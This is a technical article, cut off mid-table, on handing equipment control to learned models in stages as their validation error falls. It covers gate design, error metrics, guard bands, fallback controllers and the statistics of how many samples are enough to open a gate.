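# Releasing control to a learned model in stages as its validation error falls

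## What does it mean to release control in stages as a model's error falls?

Staged release of control means gradually handing physical equipment over to software that learns from data. Engineers have built or proposed such schemes for industrial plants, buildings, data centres and medical devices. At first the software only makes predictions, while an older, simpler controller runs the equipment. As measurements accumulate and the predictions come closer to what the instruments record, the operators let the software change settings over a wider range. Each increase in range requires a set number of observations and an average error below a set percentage.

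### How a controller uses predictions

The software contains a learned model, which is fitted to data and predicts how a physical or technical system will respond. A controller uses those predictions to choose actions. In a cooling plant, an action is often a new setpoint, which is a target value for the equipment to maintain, such as the temperature of the supply air.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one such controller in detail. Google and DeepMind ran it on the chilled-water plants of a university and a mixed commercial building. Every five minutes, it sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. For each combination, a set of neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and 24 readings that had to stay within limits. The controller discarded every combination predicted to break a limit.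 From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried another to learn more.

Other controllers plan a sequence of moves. The controller in *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (Abera and Chen, 2026) looks several steps ahead and picks the supply temperatures and airflows that use the least total cooling power. It considers only plans that keep the air and the processors below their maximum temperatures.

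Those maximum temperatures are safety constraints, which are limits on the system's state or the controller's actions that must not be crossed. A controller can always obey a limit on its own actions, such as "never set the supply air above 24 °C", because it chooses the setting. But it can obey a limit on the temperature at the servers only as well as the model predicts that temperature. Luo and colleagues therefore guaranteed the limits on actions, and designed the controller to meet the limits on readings if the model was correct.

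Since no model is exactly correct, designers add a guard band, which is extra distance kept from a safety limit to allow for prediction error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a metrology (measurement science) guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), formally defines a guard band as the interval between the limit on the true value and the stricter limit on the measured one.

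*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this approach for a simulated water-treatment plant. Security software keeps changing the plant's network addresses to confuse intruders, and a learned model first forecasts whether each change would disturb the water. One tank has alarm limits at 500 and 800 mm. A fixed guard band takes 30 mm off each end, and a further allowance covers the model's forecast error, set at the level that 99 in 100 forecasts on unseen data stay within. Forecasts must then fall inside the middle 72 per cent of the range. Only the second allowance shrinks as the model improves. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) ties its safety margin to a running average of recent errors, so the margin shrinks continuously as those errors fall.

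A staged scheme relaxes the limits on a learned model in steps. Control authority is the range of actions a controller may take without approval or override. A stage is a period of operation with a fixed amount of authority, and a gate is the test a model must pass to reach a stage with more. Every stage has a fallback controller, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one stops. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the fallback was the existing rule-based controller, and the building's management system could switch back to it. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues use an even simpler fallback, which leaves the configuration unchanged for another interval.

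### Why a new installation has little to learn from

Cooling plants of the same design face different weather, serve different loads and age differently, so a model needs data from the plant it will control. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of historical records, and many settings never varied in them because the old controller followed fixed rules. Models fitted to those records often did not use the settings to make predictions, but they still scored well because the settings had hardly changed. New data came in at about 300 samples a day, but the facility manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

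The records also cover some conditions far better than others. A regime is a set of operating conditions in which the system behaves similarly. Some of the plants that Luo and colleagues discuss have two obvious regimes. They cool the water passively in cold weather and run the chillers' compressors in warmer weather. A thousand hours of winter records contain almost no information about how the compressors behave in July. A regime is high-stakes if a prediction error in it is likely to cause harm, as in a heat wave when the plant is near full capacity.

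How much data a controller needs varies a good deal. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) reported in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* that a controller with little prior knowledge could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor "after just a few hours of exploration", which means trying out different settings on the live system. A model may well learn more about the effects of settings from a few hours of varying them than from months in which they stayed the same.

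Staged schemes usually begin in shadow mode, in which the system records the model's predictions or proposed actions without acting on them. This raises the sample count, the number of observations engineers have used to fit or validate the model, at almost no risk. However, every observation comes from the plant running under the fallback controller.

### Three ways to measure the error

Validation error is prediction error measured on data not used to fit the model. Separate data are needed because a model can follow the quirks of the data it was fitted to. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, fitted a model of cooling and other support power to four fifths of a year's records from the Frontier supercomputer. Its average error was 0.0193 megawatts on those records and 0.0259 on the remaining fifth, about a third higher.

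Three averages are common. Here, y is the actual value, ŷ is the predicted value, n is the number of observations, and Σ means the sum over all observations.

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ|
- Root mean square error: RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (y − ŷ)²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) × Σ (|y − ŷ| / |y|)

Suppose a model predicts the cooling demand of a room for three separate hours.

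| Hour | Actual (kW) | Predicted (kW) | Absolute error (kW) | Squared error (kW²) | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 210 | 10 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 250 | 240 | 10 | 100 | 4% |
| 3 | 400 | 360 | 40 | 1,600 | 10% |

The MAE is (10 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 20 kW. The RMSE is √(1,800 / 3), or about 24.5 kW, which is higher because squaring gives the one large miss more weight. The MAPE is (5 + 4 + 10) / 3, or about 6.3 per cent. In all three, a prediction that is too low counts the same as one that is too high by the same amount.

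Comparing RMSE with MAE can show whether a model makes some unusually large errors. When errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE. Abera and Chen report an MAE of 1.01 °C and an RMSE of 1.51 °C for their model of processor temperature, a ratio of 1.5, so some of its errors were much larger than a bell curve would produce.

MAPE is convenient for a gate because it has no units, so the same 5 per cent threshold can apply to a small server room and a large one. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) noted in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that most textbooks recommended MAPE, despite weaknesses that forecasters know well.

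### A running example

In an invented example, a data hall's fallback controller holds the supply air at 20 °C, and the safety constraint is that air entering the servers must never exceed 27 °C. A learned model predicts cooling demand, the heat in kilowatts that the cooling plant will have to remove over the next hour. (*A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) compares one such model with measured load, using MAE and RMSE.) The learned controller chooses the warmest setpoint at which the plant can meet the predicted demand. The model makes each prediction before the hour begins, so every hour adds one validation sample.

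| Stage | Gate to enter it | Control authority |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | None | None; predictions only |
| Narrow control | 500 hourly samples and MAPE below 10% | May move the setpoint by up to 0.5 °C |
| Wide control | 2,000 hourly samples in total and MAPE below 5% | May move the setpoint by up to 2 °C |

Without interruptions, the first gate can open after about three weeks and the second after about twelve. A model with 6.3 per cent error, as in the three-hour example, would meet the first error threshold but not the second.

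The extra degrees help because cooling equipment works more efficiently when it supplies warmer air. By the efficiency formula Abera and Chen took from earlier work, raising the supply air from 20 to 20.5 °C cuts the power needed to remove a given amount of heat by about 4 per cent, and raising it from 20 to 22 °C does so by about 15 per cent. Fans may use part of the power saved, since warmer air has to move faster to carry off the same heat.

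### The case for releasing control this way

Keeping the tight limits permanently has drawbacks. Fixed setpoints and simple rules have kept data-centre temperatures stable, but they adapt poorly to changing conditions and miss energy savings, according to *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025). *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a fifth of high-impact data-centre incidents cost more than a million dollars, and that the pressure to avoid such incidents often leads operators to choose conservative settings.

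Live comparisons give the most direct evidence of the energy savings lost to caution. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their controller and the rule-based one for three months at each site, and measured energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. Abera and Chen report a larger saving, 31.2 per cent of cooling energy, but this figure rests partly on simulation and reflects a redesign of both the data centre's work scheduling and its cooling.

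A third estimate is weaker than it looks because model error alone could produce it. Jadhav and Liu put the avoidable waste at Frontier at 85 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $5,100. They counted as waste any power the plant drew above their model's prediction, so the total is the sum of the model's under-predictions. An average error of about 0.02 megawatts, split evenly between too high and too low, would produce roughly 85 megawatt-hours of apparent waste a year even if the plant wasted nothing.

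Giving the learned controller full authority on the first day would be reckless because the records are short and leave out whole regimes, and a model can score well on them without having learned what its own settings do. The operators need a rule for when to give it more control, and measured error is an appealing basis for one because it is easy to collect. The sensors already report the true value an hour after each prediction, so the hall in the example produces 24 comparisons a day with no experiment and no risk.

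Accidents, by contrast, are too rare in the early weeks to guide decisions about releasing control. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, ties each increase in autonomy to demonstrated competence rather than to a timetable, and typically calls for hundreds of successful operations without an incident. That record can show that nothing has gone wrong so far, but prediction error also reflects near misses and gradual improvement, long before anything breaks.

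### The two assumptions underneath

One assumption behind releasing control based on average error is that average error tracks the risk of harm. The MAPE in the example covers every hour, including quiet nights, but harm occurs in the particular hours when the controller acts close to a limit and the model is wrong in the unsafe direction. The scheme therefore depends on the chance of crossing 27 °C falling as the MAPE falls from 10 to 5 per cent, or at least staying low enough to justify the wider range.

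*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved. That link would be easy to trace because meters already record energy use. The link between accuracy and overheating is harder to measure because overheating seldom happens.

The second assumption is that past error predicts future error. A gate grants authority over future hours based on error in hours already recorded, so it works only if the future hours resemble the recorded ones. But plants change. Luo and colleagues describe heat exchangers that clog over months and temperature sensors that drift out of calibration. Zhang and colleagues add that models built purely from data typically generalise poorly beyond the conditions in that data.

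Opening a gate also changes the conditions, because it lets the controller use settings that it could not use before. If the invented hall opens on 1 January, it reaches its 2,000th sample in late March. The 5 per cent error that opens the second gate was therefore measured over a winter in which the setpoint stayed within half a degree of 20 °C, but the controller still has the resulting authority in July, at 22 °C.

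## How is a staged release designed, step by step?

Engineers designing a staged release decide how many stages to have, which restrictions each stage relaxes, which test the model must pass to advance, how long it must keep passing, and who approves each advance. Published schemes differ most in which restrictions they relax.

### What the stages relax

In the running example, the data hall relaxes the limit on the size of each action. A limit of half a degree restricts the effect of a bad prediction, whatever the model got wrong. A designer can also limit how often the controller acts. Each action may then be as large as before, but the plant has time to settle and the operators have time to notice a mistake before the next action.

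Narrowing a guard band is riskier, because the protection it gives depends on the model. A 30 mm band protects a tank from overfilling if the forecast level is 20 mm too low, but not if it is 50 mm too low.

Other schemes relax the need for human approval. *Safe-SDL* sets out six levels of autonomy for automated laboratories. At Level 0 people keep full control and the software only advises. At Level 1 a person approves every step, and at Level 2 a person watches continuously. At Level 3 the software works alone within strictly defined conditions, with someone on standby, and at Level 4 people check on it periodically. Level 5, full autonomy, is theoretical. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for retail and e-commerce systems, has four levels: no autonomous action, advice only, low-risk actions approved in advance, and autonomy within set policies.

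A designer can also limit how much of the system the controller affects. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four tiers for AI agents that test and release software. At the third tier, an agent may withdraw a faulty trial release without human approval if the release reaches no more than 20 per cent of traffic.

When several settings could be relaxed, it makes sense to start with the easiest to undo. *Process-Aware Cross-Layer Adaptation for O-RAN-Enabled Industrial Systems* (2026) applies this rule to a production line with camera inspection. The controller can usually reverse a change in computing or radio capacity quickly, but lower image resolution may let defects through, and a change in conveyor speed can disrupt production planning or safety coordination. The controller should therefore start from a verified operating point and try the computing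 and radio changes first.

It also helps to relax one limit at a time. If a gate doubles both the size and the frequency of actions and the plant then runs hot, the operators cannot easily tell which change caused it.

### What opens a gate

The available evidence depends on the stage. In shadow mode, engineers can check only predictions and proposals. Once the controller acts, they can check results too. The gates that Baqar and colleagues propose change accordingly:

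| Move | Test |
|---|---|
| From advice to actions with approval | 85% of recommendations correct over 30 decisions |
| From actions with approval to narrow autonomy | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions |
| From narrow to conditional full autonomy | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |

A threshold should be based on the error that the next stage can tolerate. Suppose the data hall needs 400 kW of cooling on a hot afternoon, and the plant has 30 kW to spare at the setpoint the controller has chosen. If the prediction is 5 per cent too low, the plant plans for 20 kW less than it needs, and the spare capacity covers the shortfall. If the prediction is 10 per cent too low, the shortfall is 40 kW, and the plant is still 10 kW short after using its spare capacity. This calculation uses the error in a single hour, but the example's gate tests the average error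 over all hours.

Some gates also compare the model with its predecessor. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026), a retrained model must outperform the current one and meet absolute thresholds. The thresholds are needed because a model can outperform a bad predecessor and still be bad itself. The comparison prevents an acceptable model from replacing a better one.

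A running average can dip below a threshold by luck, so many designs add a holding time, a period during which the model must keep passing. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) demonstrates a holding time for the opposite case, where a measure of abnormal behaviour must stay above its threshold for three days before the software adapts the controller. Holding times add less evidence than they seem to because successive averages overlap. If the data hall recalculates its MAPE every hour over the latest 500 hours, two successive values share 499 hours of data. A week of passes therefore adds 168 new hourly observations, but the 168 checks are not independent.

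Finally, a person or software must approve the move to the next stage. Software can approve it as soon as the metrics meet the threshold, but a person may know of a reason to wait, such as a coming heat wave or a chiller due for repair. Baqar and colleagues combine expert review with automated tests. Operators' approval also matters in practice because they override recommendations they do not trust.

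### The whole procedure in pseudocode

The following pseudocode applies these choices to the data hall. It adds a seven-day holding time and the operator's approval to the original example.

```
stage = SHADOW
hours_passing = 0

range[SHADOW] = 0      range[NARROW] = 0.5      range[WIDE] = 2    (°C)

gate[NARROW]: samples = 500,  max_MAPE = 10,  hold = 168 hours
gate[WIDE]:   samples = 2000, max_MAPE = 5,   hold = 168 hours

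every hour:
    predict cooling demand for the coming hour
    choose the warmest setpoint that meets it, within range[stage] of 20 °C

    if stage is SHADOW:  log the prediction; fallback controller acts
    otherwise:           apply the chosen setpoint

    at the end of the hour, compare predicted and actual demand
    add the error to the validation record

    if a safety constraint was broken:
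        stage = SHADOW;  hours_passing = 0;  alert the operator

    else if stage is not WIDE:
        next = the stage after this one
        if sample count >= gate[next].samples
           and MAPE < gate[next].max_MAPE:
               hours_passing = hours_passing + 1
        else:  hours_passing = 0

        if hours_passing >= gate[next].hold and the operator approves:
               stage = next;  hours_passing = 0
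```

The demotion rule here is the simplest one, which returns the model to shadow mode after any breach. *GATE-DT* also cuts autonomy immediately, but restores it one level at a time to keep the system from switching back and forth.

The designer must also choose whether the MAPE covers every hour since installation, the latest 500 hours, or only the hours since the current stage began. With the first option, a model with mediocre accuracy in spring under narrow control could still pass the second gate because its excellent accuracy in winter, in shadow mode, lowers the average error.

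### A protocol for a water plant

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues propose an unusually specific three-phase protocol for introducing their security software into a new plant. The software changes addresses, and a learned model can block those changes. They have not tested the protocol, and all their results come from emulation.

| Phase | What the software may do | Guard band | Shortest interval between changes | Test for moving on |
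|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, 14 days | Observe and learn | Not applicable | Not applicable | Error below 0.1 for seven consecutive days |
| Conservative mode, 14 days | Change addresses | 40% of the half-width | 240 seconds | No violations in 5,000 cycles |
| Full operation | Change addresses | 20% of the half-width | 120 seconds | None |

The half-width is the distance from the middle of a safe range to either limit. For the tank with alarms at 500 and 800 mm, it is 150 mm, so the guard band at each end is 60 mm in conservative mode and 30 mm in standard mode. The allowance for forecast error adds about 11 mm in both modes. The model can therefore approve a change only if the forecast level is between about 571 and 729 mm in the second phase, or between about 541 and 759 mm in the third. Any violation in the second phase returns the plant to fixed addresses and alerts an operator.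 The protocol does not specify who approves a move to the next phase.

The second phase barely fits into its 14 days, because 5,000 cycles would require one every 242 seconds and the shortest permitted interval is 240. In the experiments, the software chose an average interval of 160 seconds when the minimum was 120. If the average were again a third above the minimum, 5,000 cycles would take about 18 and a half days. The test is also less demanding if vetoed changes count as cycles. The software vetoed about one proposal in ten with the standard guard band, and it would veto more with a wider one. Even 5,000 cycles without a violation only put an upper limit on the violation rate, and a vetoed cycle gives almost no evidence about how dangerous it is to carry out a change.

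A more basic problem with the first gate is that "error" could mean either of two quantities. The operators' dashboard would show tracking error, which measures how far the plant strays from its setpoint. But in shadow mode the software changes nothing, so tracking error depends on the plant and its ordinary controls. It was 0.042 in the emulated plant without any address changes. If the gate uses tracking error, a plant like that one would pass however bad the model was.

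If the gate uses forecast error instead, the threshold is very loose. On a scale where 1 is the full width of the safe range, the model's RMSE was 0.012 on unseen data, and 99% of its errors were below 0.038. A model with eight times that RMSE could still pass, although its typical error would be nearly as large as the standard guard band.

### Testing the threshold against the drift experiment

An experiment in the same paper shows what a threshold of 0.1 might achieve if engineers measured tracking error with the software in full operation. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues imitated worn pumps and stiff valves by changing the pump and valve settings in the model while leaving the simulated plant unchanged. They ran the system 50 times at each level of mismatch, for 30 minutes per run. They counted a violation when a tank level or the water's acidity stayed outside its limits for two consecutive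 one-second readings.

| Mismatch between model and plant | Tracking error | Violations in 50 runs | Result with a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0 | Pass |
| Pump efficiency 5% lower | 0.062 | 0 | Pass |
| Pump efficiency 10% lower | 0.089 | 1 | Pass |
| Valve friction 15% higher | 0.134 | 3 | Stop |
| Pump and valve faults combined | 0.178 | 5 | Stop |

At first sight the threshold seems sensible, because it would stop the two models with the most violations. It would pass one model that had allowed a violation, but the conservative phase might catch that model, since a single violation ends that phase.

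Fifty runs are enough to show that violations rose with error, but too few to show that 0.1 is the right threshold. If no run had more than one violation, a standard test for trend across the five rows shows that a pattern this strong would arise by chance roughly one time in a thousand. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, two equally safe models would differ by at least as much as one violation against three about six times in ten, and by at least as much as one against five about twice in ten. The experiment therefore cannot establish that the model at 0.089 is safer than the one at 0.134, or even the one at 0.178.

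A set of runs without violations also does not show that a model is safe. With no violations in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. With one violation, it could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their main comparison, where their system had no violations and its closest rival had five. That difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, which would have required six violations against none with 50 runs for each system.

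The experiment also showed that as the mismatch grew, the software vetoed more address changes, and the share of an intruder's probes that it detected fell from 94 to 78 per cent. The learned model kept the water fairly safe partly by preventing address changes that help detect intruders. A gate that counts only violations would miss this loss of detection and favour a controller that hardly acts.

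### Phases without numbers

LC-Opt is a simulation benchmark for liquid cooling, based on the Frontier supercomputer. Its developers, Naug and colleagues, plan four phases before any wider release of a controller in a real data centre. They would first train controllers in simulation and add rules that stop them from breaking temperature or power limits. They would then test the controllers on a small physical cooling rig, which would also show whether the simulation responds as real equipment does. Third, they would run the controllers in shadow mode in a working data centre. In the fourth phase, a controller would take supervised control of a non-critical part of the cooling system.

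This plan includes a test rig, which the water-plant protocol leaves out. Shadow mode can show what a controller would have done, but not how the equipment would have responded. A test rig gives real responses to the controller's actions before any of them can harm a working system. However, the plan has no error thresholds, sample counts or holding times, so two operators following it could move to the next stage at very different times.

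Starting with part of the system limits the harm, but success there may not carry over to the whole. In simulation, the best learned controller kept the servers within their ideal temperature range 95.6 per cent of the time when two cooling towers served five cabinets, and 86.2 per cent when the same towers served fifteen. The rule-based controller also fell, from 76.9 to 68.2 per cent, so the larger system was probably harder to cool, and a gate based on the smaller system would not have measured that difficulty.

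An earlier design for nuclear reactors defines its phases by what the engineers know about the error. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, used several digital twins, which in their system are learned models that estimate a reactor's condition, predict its behaviour and help to rank possible actions. The system recommends actions to an operator, and the team tested it on a simulated reactor that was losing coolant flow. The models go through three phases:

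- In *scoping*, developers with limited knowledge choose both the model's settings and the criteria for accepting it. The model's uncertainty is large, and nobody knows how it will affect the operator's decisions.
- In *refinement*, the uncertainty may still be large, but the developers have worked out its effects well enough to know where they need more knowledge. Lin and colleagues expect this phase to take the most resources.
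- In *maturation*, the remaining uncertainty is negligible compared with the reactor's layers of protection, and the work turns to licensing and use.

A model has to meet its acceptance criteria in every phase. Lin and colleagues point out that meeting them means little at the start, because the people who set the criteria may not yet know which errors matter. The same objection applies to the 5 and 10 per cent thresholds in the data hall. If the engineers chose them before they understood how demand errors lead to hot servers, meeting them shows only that the model is as accurate as the engineers guessed it should be. The reactor scheme lets the threshold improve between phases.

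The paper placed its own models in the scoping phase. After each action, a separate check compares the reactor's actual state with the predicted one. If the gap exceeds a limit, the system alerts the operator and recommends an emergency shutdown.

*GURU* (2026), which includes a plan for a very small reactor, rules out basing safety on a learned controller's average accuracy. In the final stage, developers would train controllers on a model of the reactor and a large library of faults. A separate check based on validated physics would block any action outside a verified range. The developers would report the controller's performance separately from that of the whole protected system, because a controller that is accurate on average can still propose an action that should be blocked.

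### Releasing control continuously

Stages are not the only option. The limits can also loosen a little with every improvement in the model. In the data hall, a continuous rule might set the permitted range as follows, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2 °C:

range = 2 °C × (10 − MAPE) / 5

| MAPE | Range with stages | Range with the continuous rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.5 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 6.3% | 0.5 °C | 1.48 °C |
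| 5.1% | 0.5 °C | 1.96 °C |
| 4.9% | 2 °C | 2 °C |

The table assumes that the sample counts are already high enough. When validation error falls from 5.1 to 4.9 per cent, the staged scheme quadruples the controller's range for an improvement that could easily be chance. The continuous rule avoids this jump by releasing control earlier. At 6.3 per cent it already allows nearly three times as much range as the staged scheme, and by 5.1 per cent it has granted almost the full range, so the drop to 4.9 per cent changes little.

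A forecaster for AI agents shows the mechanism in detail. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, predicts how many tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for AI models, an agent's next action will use. The software allows the action only if this cautious estimate fits the remaining budget:

estimate = forecast + z × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecaster's past errors, and z sets the level of caution. For a 5 per cent risk of underestimating how many tokens an action will use, z is about 1.645, provided the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose 5,000 tokens remain and the forecast is 3,000. If σ is 1,500, the estimate is about 5,470 and the software refuses the action. If σ has fallen to 500, the estimate is about 3,820 and the software allows the same action, without anyone opening a gate or changing a threshold.

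Before it has any data, the forecaster assumes the agent will use its full allowance of output. In a simulated test, its error fell from about 4,000 tokens to the level of random variation within about 20 observations. On real conversations, where errors did not follow a bell curve, a margin meant to hold 95 per cent of the time held only 92 per cent. Besanson's software calculates σ from its whole history, so a sudden run of bad forecasts after thousands of good ones would widen the margin only slowly.

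In a second kind of continuous release, the fallback controller keeps working and does less as the model improves, so no formula is needed to link the model's authority to its past error. *On-sky demonstration of self-learning predictive control with MagAO-X* (Haffert, Males and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement on a telescope instrument that corrects blurring by reshaping a mirror. A conventional controller reacts to the distortion it has just measured, while a learned model predicts the next distortion, and the instrument adds the two corrections together. Better predictions leave less distortion for the conventional controller to correct.

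Even this scheme held the model back at first. The model trained on 3,000 measurements, about a second and a half of data, before it began to act, but it did not have to meet an error threshold. With both controllers working, the image moved about a third less than with the conventional controller alone. The system took 2,000 measurements a second, too fast for anyone to approve each increase in the model's role. A bad prediction also does little harm, since it blurs an image for a moment.

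*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) adapts the idea to systems that must stay within limits. A safety controller does nothing while the system is well within a permitted band around its target, and steers it back as it nears the edge. In simulations, the controller had to act strongly while the model was poor, and hardly at all once the model had learned from enough data. The controller responds to the system's current position, so its protection does not depend on a good average from the previous month.

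Stages are practical for equipment that can do real harm because conditions stay roughly constant within each stage, so engineers know which conditions a month of error measurements describes. Each gate also gives an operator a definite chance to refuse the change, and leaves a record of who approved it and why. Under a continuous rule, the limits may shift while engineers are measuring the error, and a week of low error that occurs by chance can loosen them without anyone noticing.

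The two approaches also work together. The data hall could keep its staged limits of 0.5 and 2 °C, which only an operator can raise, and apply the continuous rule within them. A rise in error would then narrow the range immediately, but a fall could not widen it past the limit the operator had approved.

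## How many samples are enough to open a gate?

A measured MAPE depends partly on which hours the engineers happened to record, so a model whose long-run error is above the threshold can pass by luck. More samples make this less likely, but hourly samples from one plant help much less than the same number of independent samples would.

### The sampling error of a MAPE

Suppose the data hall calculates its MAPE over the latest 500 hours and gets 4.5 per cent. The hourly percentage errors have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The standard error of the MAPE, which is its typical distance from the long-run value, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent observations:

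standard error = 6 / √500 ≈ 0.27 points

Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured MAPE gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit. If engineers repeated the whole measurement many times, about 95 per cent of the limits would lie above the true MAPE. Here the limit is about 4.9 per cent, so a gate that requires it to be below 5 per cent would barely open.

This calculation treats the 500 errors as independent, and hourly errors seldom are. If the model misses badly at 2 p.m. because a customer has started a large computing job, it will probably miss badly at 3 p.m. too. Lag-one autocorrelation measures this persistence as the correlation between one hour's error and the next hour's. Suppose it is 0.9, and that the correlation fades by the same factor each hour, to 0.81 after two hours and 0.73 after three. The effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate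 the average equally well, is then:

effective sample = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) = 500 × 0.1 / 1.9 ≈ 26

Here ρ is the lag-one autocorrelation. The standard error rises to about 1.2 points and the upper limit to about 6.4 per cent, so the gate stays shut.

| Lag-one autocorrelation | Effective sample from 500 hours | Upper limit on MAPE | 5% gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.9% | Opens |
| 0.5 | 167 | 5.3% | Stays shut |
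| 0.9 | 26 | 6.4% | Stays shut |

In this example, any autocorrelation above about 0.12 keeps the gate shut. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, a model whose measured error stayed at 4.5 per cent would need about 7,400 hours, or ten months, to pass. A model with a measured error of 4 per cent would need about 1,850 hours, and one at 3 per cent about 460. The original gate's 2,000 hours are enough for a model with some accuracy to spare, but far too few for one close to the threshold.

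Even 6.4 per cent is probably too low. Absolute errors cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few errors are very large. With only 26 effective observations, a sample can easily contain too few of these large errors, which makes both the average and the standard deviation too small.

In the water-plant study, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues set their allowance for forecast error from 64,800 validation samples. These are one-second readings from a single 18-hour stretch, less than one full day of the plant's routine. If the forecast errors persisted for about five minutes at a time, the samples would carry about as much information as 100 independent observations. Only about one of those would lie beyond the 99th percentile, on which the allowance depends.

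### Checking again and again

Suppose a model's true MAPE is 5.5 per cent, the standard error of its measured average is 0.5 points, and the gate compares that average with 5 per cent. The model passes if the average is at least one standard error below the true value, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Over ten independent checks, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82 per cent.

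The data hall's software checks the rolling average every hour. Successive averages overlap, so the chance of a lucky pass grows more slowly than it would with independent checks. But the average keeps varying around 5.5 per cent for as long as the plant runs, so it will eventually fall below 5, and a holding time delays this but doesn't prevent it.

If the gate tested the upper limit instead of the average, the same model would pass a single check only about 0.4 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten checks about 4 per cent of the time. A model with a true MAPE of exactly 5 per cent would still have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of the ten, although its chance of passing each check is only 5 per cent.

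The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the checks. With ten checks planned, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the upper limit becomes the average plus 2.58 standard errors. The model's measured error must then be below about 3.7 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for a single check. If nobody knows how many checks there will be, check number k can get 5% / (k × (k + 1)), which is 2.5 per cent for the first check, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, and the method works even if the checks share data. Its drawback is that the gate gets harder to pass after each failed check, even for a good model.

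Sequential tests, which statisticians designed for data that people inspect as they arrive, waste less evidence. One type keeps a running score, much like a gambler's balance. Suppose the operators call an hour bad if the model predicts demand more than 30 kW too low, and they want evidence that fewer than 1 hour in 100 is bad. The score starts at 1 and changes every hour:

- After a good hour, multiply it by 0.998 / 0.99, or about 1.008.
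- After a bad hour, multiply it by 0.002 / 0.01, or 0.2.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result for a good model, with 0.2 per cent bad hours, divided by its probability for a borderline model, with 1 per cent. For the borderline model the multipliers average exactly 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. For any worse model, the game loses money on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise stopping at 20 would make a profit on average. The gate can therefore open as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent risk of admitting a model with 1 per cent or more bad hours, however often the software checks.

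A model with no bad hours reaches a score of 20 after 373 hours. A test that allowed only one check, at a time fixed in advance, would need 299 clean hours, so checking every hour adds 74 hours. Each bad hour adds another 200. The guarantee does not hold under strong autocorrelation, because it requires the borderline model to have at least a 1 per cent chance of a bad hour in every hour, whatever has just happened. If the bad hours all fall in heat waves, the score can reach 20 during a mild month. Scoring whole days or weeks reduces this problem but makes the test slower.

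Retraining gives a model another way to pass by luck. Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, designs software that chooses what an electron microscope should measure next. He warns that an adaptive controller can overfit a small validation set that it uses repeatedly. The same would happen in the data hall if engineers adjusted the model after each failed check and tested it again on the same 500 hours. They would end up with the version that best fit those hours, so each new version needs to be tested on new ones.

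*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a rule for promoting AI agents that uses separate batches to avoid overlapping data. A professional corrects the agent's work, and the software records the share of outputs in each batch that needed correction. To gain autonomy in a skill, the agent needs a correction rate below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three batches earlier. It must also meet a quality score if a validated one exists, and a person must authorise the move.

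The comparison with the earlier batch adds little evidence. An agent that had not improved at all would beat its earlier rate nearly half the time by chance. An agent that needed no corrections three batches ago cannot beat that rate, so it fails the comparison. Promotion therefore depends mostly on the fixed threshold, but the correction rate also falls if the reviewer stops reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers with periodic planted checks. Their pilot measured the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition, without confidence intervals, and did not test the promotion rule.

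### What a clean record can prove

Some gates count violations instead of averaging errors. The operators hope to see none, and the usual formula for a standard error gives zero when nothing has gone wrong. They can calculate an upper limit another way. If each trial has a chance p of a violation, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

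(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
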